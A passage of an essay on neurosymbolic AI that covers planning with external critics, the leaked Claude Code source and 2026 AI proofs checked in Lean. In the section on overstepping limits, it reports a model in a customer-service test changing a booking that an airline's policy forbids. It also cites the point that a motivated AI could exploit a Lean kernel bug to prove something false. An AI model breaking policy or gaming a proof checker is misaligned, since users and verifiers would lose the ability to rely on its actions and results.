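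3. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system can return it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The feedback may only say that the plan is wrong, or it may list every error or suggest a repair.

The loop is sound if the hard critics are sound, because it returns only plans that pass them. It is incomplete because the model may never propose a valid plan.

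With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the success rate reached 82% on Blocks World and 70% on Logistics, but only about 10% on the disguised version of Blocks World. If every round were an independent attempt with GPT-4's earlier success rates (34.3% and 4.3%), 15 rounds would solve nearly all the ordinary problems and about half the disguised ones:

1 − (1 − 0.043)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48

The actual results were well below this, so the model must have kept failing on the same problems despite the feedback. A checker only rejects bad plans, so the model still has to produce a good one itself.

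The checks also have to come from outside the model. Kambhampati's group had GPT-4 criticise its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, in which connected points need different colours. It did worse than when it didn't criticise them, because it rejected correct colourings it had already found.

Kambhampati and colleagues think LLM-Modulo has an advantage on problems that no single solver covers, because people can add critics one at a time. In a travel-planning test, separate critics checked constraints such as the user's budget, and success rates rose about sixfold from a very low level. The model can also draft the domain file that VAL needs, which an expert then corrects once for the whole domain. The model thus does much of the work that Cyc's ontologists did by hand.

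### Leaving the planning to a planner

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, automate the whole process. A language model turns an English request into PDDL files, and a planner searches for a plan. The model then uses error messages from the planner and a validator to choose a specialised prompt for repairing the files, such as one for syntax or missing constraints. It can do this for up to four rounds. Finally, it translates the plan back into English.

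The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved with and without this machinery. The first four tasks come from PlanBench and the other three from Natural Plan, the scheduling test that Amonkar and colleagues also used.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots (moving and stacking crates) | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
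| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocks World, disguised | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, disguised | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

GPT-5.4's results on PlanBench went from poor to nearly perfect with the planner. Gemini 3 Flash was already nearly perfect without it and gained nothing, so the planner made up for a weakness of GPT-5.4, not of language models in general. GPT-5.4's scores without the planner are surprisingly low, because the older GPT-5 had solved many much larger tasks. GPT-5.4's settings may explain part of the gap.

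Neither model gained much on the scheduling tasks, and those scores are less certain. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, marked the answers, and its scores for the same outputs differed by up to 12 points across three runs. The official answers for trips count a travel day in both cities, whereas GPT-5 counts it only in the city of departure, which may be why GPT-5.4 did so badly on trips.

Symbolic tools can also make a model perform worse. In Sokoban corridors of 90 to 100 squares, they raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%.

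All these systems call a language model for every new problem. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue for using the model earlier, to write a solver for a whole family of problems. People can verify that program once, then run it on each new problem with little compute and little or no help from a language model. Lawsen's request for a program that prints the Hanoi moves was a simple case of the same idea.

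How much needs verifying depends on what the model writes. If it writes only a heuristic for an existing planner, a bad heuristic may slow the search but can't make the planner accept an invalid plan. If it writes the entire planner, someone has to verify that program or run VAL on each plan it produces. Katz and colleagues propose having models write planning code as a research direction and acknowledge that current methods have limitations. This approach would combine symbolic planning with Sutton's preference for learning, since a trained network would write the symbolic program.

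### How much the word "neurosymbolic" covers

Researchers disagree about which of these systems should be called neurosymbolic. Kambhampati and colleagues think the name is an "undeserved badge" for pipelines that only translate a problem and pass it to a solver. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, use the name more generously and describe the field as a "broad church". They argue that AI needs more than scaled-up models, and that neurosymbolic methods are the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

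Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, widen the term further. They place AI systems on four scales, whose initials spell RAIL:

- Reasoning runs from implicit inference inside a network to formal logic.
- Assurances run from no built-in requirements to guarantees by design.
- Interfacing runs from vectors that people can't read to symbols with exact meanings.
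- Learning covers how far a system relies on fixed knowledge, on data or on a mixture that changes over time.

A language model with a Python interpreter reasons more explicitly than one without, and unit tests can provide some assurance that its code works. However, the model may still choose the wrong tool or misread the result.

On this account, the symbolic part can be any computer program, and even the "glue code" that connects the parts of a commercial product makes the product implicitly neurosymbolic. The scales may help engineers decide what to add to a system, though Chiatti and colleagues say their treatment is only qualitative so far. But such a broad sense of "neurosymbolic" can't help settle whether AI needs symbols. Almost every AI product contains glue code, so hardly any successful product could count as evidence against the claim that it does.

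### What the leaked Claude Code files contain

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in March 2026 when a routine update included a debugging file, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, saw the code as a "massive vindication" of his long campaign for neurosymbolic AI. He described the file print.ts as the program's 3,167-line "kernel". He said it does pattern matching in the style of classical AI, largely through an if-then structure with 486 branch points, because Anthropic could not trust a pure language model to do this. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

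Other analyses support the numbers but not the description. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* reports that the 3,167 lines are a single function within print.ts. The function runs the agent, but it also handles keyboard interruptions, rate limits, logins to Amazon's cloud service, plugin loading and switching between models. Little of this involves reasoning about a user's code. Vaughan (2026), in *Claude Code Source Leak*, reports the 486 branch points as cyclomatic complexity, a measure of the number of paths through a piece of code. Programmers usually take a high value to mean that code is hard to test, not that it is intelligent. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part "a mess".

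The best-known pattern matching in the leak is in another file, which uses a short list of words such as "horrible" and "awful" to detect frustrated users.

The main loop also seems to be elsewhere. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, by 0xlumos, locates it in a file called query.ts, which bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) calls the heart of the program. The loop sends the conversation and a list of tools to the model, which replies with text, requests to use tools, or both. Ordinary code checks whether each request is allowed, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model makes no more requests or the program reaches some limit.

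The model's output therefore determines the agent's next step. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same design in two other agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenCode.

Claude Code's leaked source code contains some classical symbolic processing. Before Claude Code runs a shell command, it parses the command into a syntax tree and checks each part against explicit rules. This formal check on an unreliable component supports a version of the checking claim. But the rules only determine which commands may run, and the model still has to work out how to fix a bug.

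### Whose success is it?

Marcus's stronger argument does not depend on print.ts. He says that when a model runs code, symbolic AI does an important part of the work. Compilers and test suites are symbolic programs, and they are exact in ways that a language model is not. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) similarly argues that code lets interpreters and solvers check and refine a model's reasoning, though it does not replace that reasoning.

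Someone can accept this version of the tool claim and still deny that it vindicates classical AI. In a classical system, the symbols represent what the system knows about its subject. Cyc, for example, uses a rule that people love their children to help answer questions about parents. The branches in print.ts handle matters such as logins and rate limits, and contain no comparable knowledge about the software users want to write. If ordinary program code around a network counted as knowledge representation, so would the code for a chatbot's login page.

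The model also does much of the designing. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton objected to people building in what they had already discovered. A coding agent chooses its own tools and can write new ones. According to Tech Trenches, Boris Cherny, Anthropic's lead engineer for Claude Code, said in December 2025 that Claude Code had written all of his contributions to its own code in the previous 30 days. People still decided what the program should do, but it is no longer accurate to call its code "hand-built".

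*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis that classed only 1.6% of Claude Code's codebase as AI decision logic and the rest as operational machinery. If Marcus cited this figure, it would not show how much of the agent's skill comes from that code rather than from the model's weights, because the codebase doesn't include the weights.

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven coding agents. They call everything in an agent except the model its "harness". The smallest agent, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, the command line. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in software projects, are in the same range as those of agents a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the developers reported the scores themselves, using different models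 at different times. But if hand-written logic were the main source of an agent's skill, an agent with such a small harness should do much worse.

A better harness can still help. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that starts with little more than a command line and automatically improves its own harness. It reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and the improved harness also worked with other families of models. The gains came from changes to the tools, the memory and the code connecting them to the model. Changing only the model's instructions did not help. Marcus could take this as evidence that explicit structure matters, though Sutton could reply that automatic search found the structure.

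### Changing one thing at a time

Many comparisons can't separate the two explanations because they change both the model and the harness. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) tests how well agents can reconstruct the state of a project from its files. In its tests, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 scored nearly twice as high on the main measure as a simpler agent with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the paper, this result compares complete agents, not models.

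A better experiment would test the same model with no tools, with general tools such as a command line and Python, and with those tools plus expert-written rules about the subject. If the general tools produced most of the gain, that would support the claim about tools but not the need for hand-built knowledge. Marcus's case would be stronger if the experts' rules added a lot more and continued to do so as models improved.

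Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. In Symbolica's tests on ARC-AGI-2, the same models scored much higher when they could run code, while Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools lowered its score on ARC-AGI-3. The solver's lead on standard logic tests shrank, as Sutton would expect, but it reappeared on longer deductions.

Hand-written rules are probably most promising where an organisation sets its own rules and they must hold every time. In *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, Winikoff studied a customer-service test in which a model has to follow an airline's written policy. Qwen3-Max failed 7 of the 50 cases he examined. In one, it treated a booking as less than 24 hours old because it compared the dates but not the times. In another, it changed a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids. A few lines of code in the booking tools could have blocked both actions.

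Winikoff argues that simple symbolic checks would easily prevent policy errors of this kind. It is less clear that they would prevent another of the failures, in which the model did not cancel a flight although the policy allowed it, because a check that runs only when the model tries to act can't catch a failure to act. Winikoff did not build the checks, so running Qwen3-Max on the same cases with and without them would be a small but direct test of what hand-written rules add.

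## Mathematical proof: language models and proof checkers

The rules of mathematical proof are exact, unlike an airline's policy, which leaves some cases open to argument. Each step has to follow from earlier ones, and a program can check this without any information about how someone found the proof. Checking a proof is therefore a separate job from finding one, and classical AI programs have long been good at the first but discovered few important proofs. In 2026 language models discovered many, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Symbolic programs then confirmed the proof.

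### Searching for a contradiction

The best-known classical method for finding proofs is resolution, which Alan Robinson published in 1965. From "P or Q" and "not P, or R", it derives "Q or R". From "P or Q" and "not P", it derives Q, which modus ponens cannot do. To prove a theorem, the program adds the theorem's negation to the premises and looks for a contradiction, as in Cyc's argument about the smiling parent.

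Suppose we want to prove that if a < b, then b < a is false. The program starts with four clauses, where x, y and z can stand for anything:

1. Not x < y, or not y < z, or x < z
2. Not x < x
3. a < b
4. b < a (the opposite of what we want to prove)

The program sets x to a and y to b, then combines clauses 1 and 3 into "not b < z, or a < z". It then sets z to a and combines the result with clause 4 to get a < a, which contradicts clause 2. Resolution is sound, and it will eventually find a contradiction if the clauses contain one.

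That may take a very long time. Clause 1 also combines with itself to give a rule about chains of four numbers, then five, then six, none of which helps here. If a program started with 100 clauses and every pair produced a new one, it would have about 80 trillion after three rounds. Heuristics such as trying short clauses first help. But mathematicians usually reach deep theorems through new concepts and intermediate results, called lemmas, and the resolution rule does not favour useful lemmas over useless ones.

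The most famous success of classical proof search came in 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether one equation, together with the rule that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, was enough to derive all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not":

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

If + means "or" and n means "not", the equation is easy to confirm. It is much harder to show that everything obeying the equation also obeys the other laws. Alfred Tarski, a leading twentieth-century logician, worked on the problem without solving it. William McCune's program EQP, which used a method related to resolution but designed for equations, found a proof in about eight days.

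Few open problems in mathematics suit this kind of search as well as this one did, because it involved only a handful of short equations and no other theory. Steve Winker had also shown that deriving any one of several simpler conditions would be enough, which gave EQP an easier goal.

### A statement as a type and a proof as a term

Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is mainly a language for writing proofs and checking them. This Lean proof shows that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

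```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) :
    P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces P and Q as statements. The second line is the statement we want to prove. Lean treats it as a type, like the types for whole numbers and text in other programming languages, and the members of that type are the statement's proofs.

The third line is a term, here a function. It takes any proof h of "P and Q", which consists of a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns the two parts in the opposite order. To check the theorem, Lean only has to check that this term has the type on the second line. If someone wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the term would supply a proof of P where the type requires a proof of Q, and Lean would reject it.

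People rarely write long terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands such as "split this into two cases", and Lean builds the term from them. A tactic may contain a bug, and an AI system may write nonsense, but the finished term must still pass a final check by Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore does not need to trust the person or program that produced the proof.

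Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that it has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, from over 700 contributors. Like Cyc, Mathlib is a large store of knowledge in a formal language. But mathematical definitions are exact, without exceptions like the horse born with two heads, and Lean's kernel rejects any theorem that does not follow from what is already there. Cyc's ontologists had no comparable test for whether "people love their children" was true enough to include.

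Putting proofs into this form used to be slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper.

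### AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof put Lean inside the training of a neural network. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described the method in Nature in 2025. They first trained a network on text about mathematics and code, and then on human proofs from Mathlib. A language model also turned about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements, which served as exercises. AlphaProof then went through the following loop:

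1. The network receives a statement to prove or disprove, together with the facts available so far.
2. It suggests several tactics, and a search program follows the most promising ones, as AlphaGo did with moves in Go.
3. Lean applies each tactic and returns either an error or the goals that remain.
4. If no goals remain, AlphaProof has a proof. Training then makes the successful tactics more probable and improves the network's estimate of how far a position is from a finished proof.
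5. AlphaProof tries more statements with the improved network, so problems that were once out of reach become solvable.

The translations did not have to be accurate, because even a mistranslated exercise is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can reliably check the attempt. This gave the network far more practice problems than people could have written or graded.

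For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test. It generated many variants of each problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and trained on them for two to three days.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, has six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. A related system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants, who have two sessions of four and a half hours. People also translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

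Chiatti and colleagues credit AlphaProof's performance to its tight combination of learned search and explicit proofs. They note that people can inspect the result but not the search, since AlphaProof can't explain why it suggests a particular lemma.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, language models solved Olympiad problems without that combination. At the 2025 contest, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without using Lean, and kept to the contestants' time limit. The contest's coordinators graded Gemini's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

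Harmonic, a start-up whose system writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems, so a formal system did as well as those that wrote in prose. But the prose results are strong evidence that a machine can produce long, correct mathematical arguments without reasoning in a formal language. They are weaker evidence about what training requires, because the models may have learned much of what they knew from rewards for answers that a program can check.

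### Five results from 2026

Research problems are harder than Olympiad problems, and nobody knows in advance whether a solution exists. The table shows how people verified five of the best-known AI results of 2026.

| Month | Result | Found by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | OpenAI model | Nine outside mathematicians |
| July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | Fable, an Anthropic model | Direct calculation |
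| October | Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions | OpenAI model | Computer, then a committee of five experts |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Levent Alpöge and Claude | Lean and several independent checkers |
| November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI models, separately | Lean |

In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this, and mathematicians verified the proof. As far as is known, the model did not use a proof checker, so this is the clearest case of a model making a major discovery without formal tools.

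Refuting the Jacobian conjecture did not require a proof checker either. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn, for example, three numbers into three others. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. A single map refutes this if its determinant is a nonzero constant and it sends two different points to the same place. Anyone with an algebra program can check both conditions by expanding the determinant and substituting the two points. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, but brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

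Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's computer-checked proof establishes that the quantum version is mathematically well defined, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The experts still had useful work to do, because no proof checker can determine whether a formal definition captures what physicists mean by the theory. They said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which its proof relied.

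VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas look almost the same for larger matrices too, but there is a fast method for the determinant and none was known for the permanent. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of roughly

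exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c (log n)^(1/3))

on the number of additions and multiplications that an n × n permanent requires, for some positive constant c. Any polynomial in n has a fixed exponent, whereas the exponent here keeps growing, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's proof, released later the same day, has 5/4 where Anthropic's has 4/3. Both came with Lean versions, but it is unclear whether the models had also used Lean to find the arguments.

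Roughly speaking, the Riemann hypothesis is that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by not much more than √n. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for months. He guided the model towards an analogy with a related problem that mathematicians had already solved, and Claude did much of the technical work. Formalisation seems to have come after the main ideas, though Claude may have tested some steps in Lean along the way.

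Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines. The written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Other people could therefore realistically check the result only through the formal proof.

### Why checking each step matters

As the Tower of Hanoi example showed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has almost no chance of writing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If a checker rejects each bad step immediately and the model tries again, it needs only about 1,010 attempts. The model still has to choose steps that help complete the proof, because a valid step can be useless. But its mistakes no longer accumulate, which makes proofs of millions of lines possible.

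The record of retractions also favours checked proofs, though less strongly than it may seem. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 20 November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been wrong. OpenAI had released 722 papers of AI mathematics in October, 290 of them with Lean code. By mid-November it had retracted three, all without Lean code. If papers with and without Lean code had been equally likely to need retraction, there would still have been about a 21% chance that all three were papers without it. Hardly anyone had read most of the papers closely, so more errors may turn up. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to trust the checked papers.

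Some mathematicians already hold back results until a proof checker has verified them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Buckmaster did this with a result that Lean had not yet verified.

### Believing a proof that nobody has understood

One of OpenAI's October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Aaronson was fairly sure the proof was right because it had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had yet understood it.

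In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He believes results that Lean has verified, but says he does not know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. That fairly describes how most people will come to believe the Riemann hypothesis. However, Lean is an unusually good authority, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check.

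The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and that two separate tools had confirmed it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. In one set of checks, described by Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, all 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.

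The remaining worry is a bug in the kernel. Aaronson points out that past kernel bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a bug to prove something false. Independent kernels reduce this risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one such kernel, written in the programming language Rust, accepted the entire exported proof in under 28 minutes. Two of the other checkers have formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

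A certificate does not explain why a theorem is true, which is much of what mathematicians want from a proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems, but its 265-page second draft still reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that the guide does not prove. Shortening the formal proof has gone much faster. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version that passed checks by six kernels and has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length.

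### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

This reads "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". Lean accepts it as well-formed, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

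People would discover this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to exclude zero but types a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement covers no cases and is trivially true. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it under the name "Fermat's Last Theorem".

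Something similar happened with the Riemann hypothesis. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of a forum for Lean users, a reviewer examined a project that claimed to prove it. The reviewer found that the project's theorem called RH was trivial and could not be applied to the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. The theorem required a symmetry between the values at s and 1 − s that this function lacks, since it is 0 at −2 but about 1.202 at 3. Another part of the project defined the statement "main_outline_available" as "True".

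Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because experts had already written and vetted the statement in Mathlib. The statement is roughly that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. A mathematician can check that line, and the definition of ζ behind it, without reading any of the 17 million lines of proof.

Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. Buzzard reports that the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He says the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This evidence is reasonable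 because most mistakes in such a complicated list would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove, but some could make it easier to prove.

Readers can also wrongly assume that the Lean code covers the whole paper. Of OpenAI's 290 papers with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more than that.

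Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, oppose calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, which they think could do lasting damage. They favour a large, coordinated effort if it is done carefully. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so human attention is now most valuable for definitions and theorem statements.

### Where there is no theorem to state

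How useful these methods are outside mathematics depends partly on how much they need something exact to check. After the Riemann proof, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as including the work of improving AI itself. Software is an obvious candidate because a program can run tests or check code against a specification. But a specification, like a theorem statement, can be wrong. A proof that a hospital's scheduling program follows its rules is of little use if the rules omit that a bed needs cleaning after a patient is discharged.

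In many subjects, the central question has no formal specification. A program can check the arithmetic in a tax return and apply written limits, but whether a dinner was a business expense depends on what happened there and how a court would interpret the law. Someone could define "business expense" formally and derive the answer logically, but people would then argue about the definition.

Without a formal check, people and models have to judge arguments directly. In an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a new result about the zeta function. Anthropic describes how Claude had several copies of itself review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined them. GPT-4 had made its answers worse by criticising them, so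 it would be progress if a newer model could usefully review its own work. But copies of one model may miss the same errors. A second proof from scratch is also a much stronger test in number theory than in tax law, where two careful experts can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.
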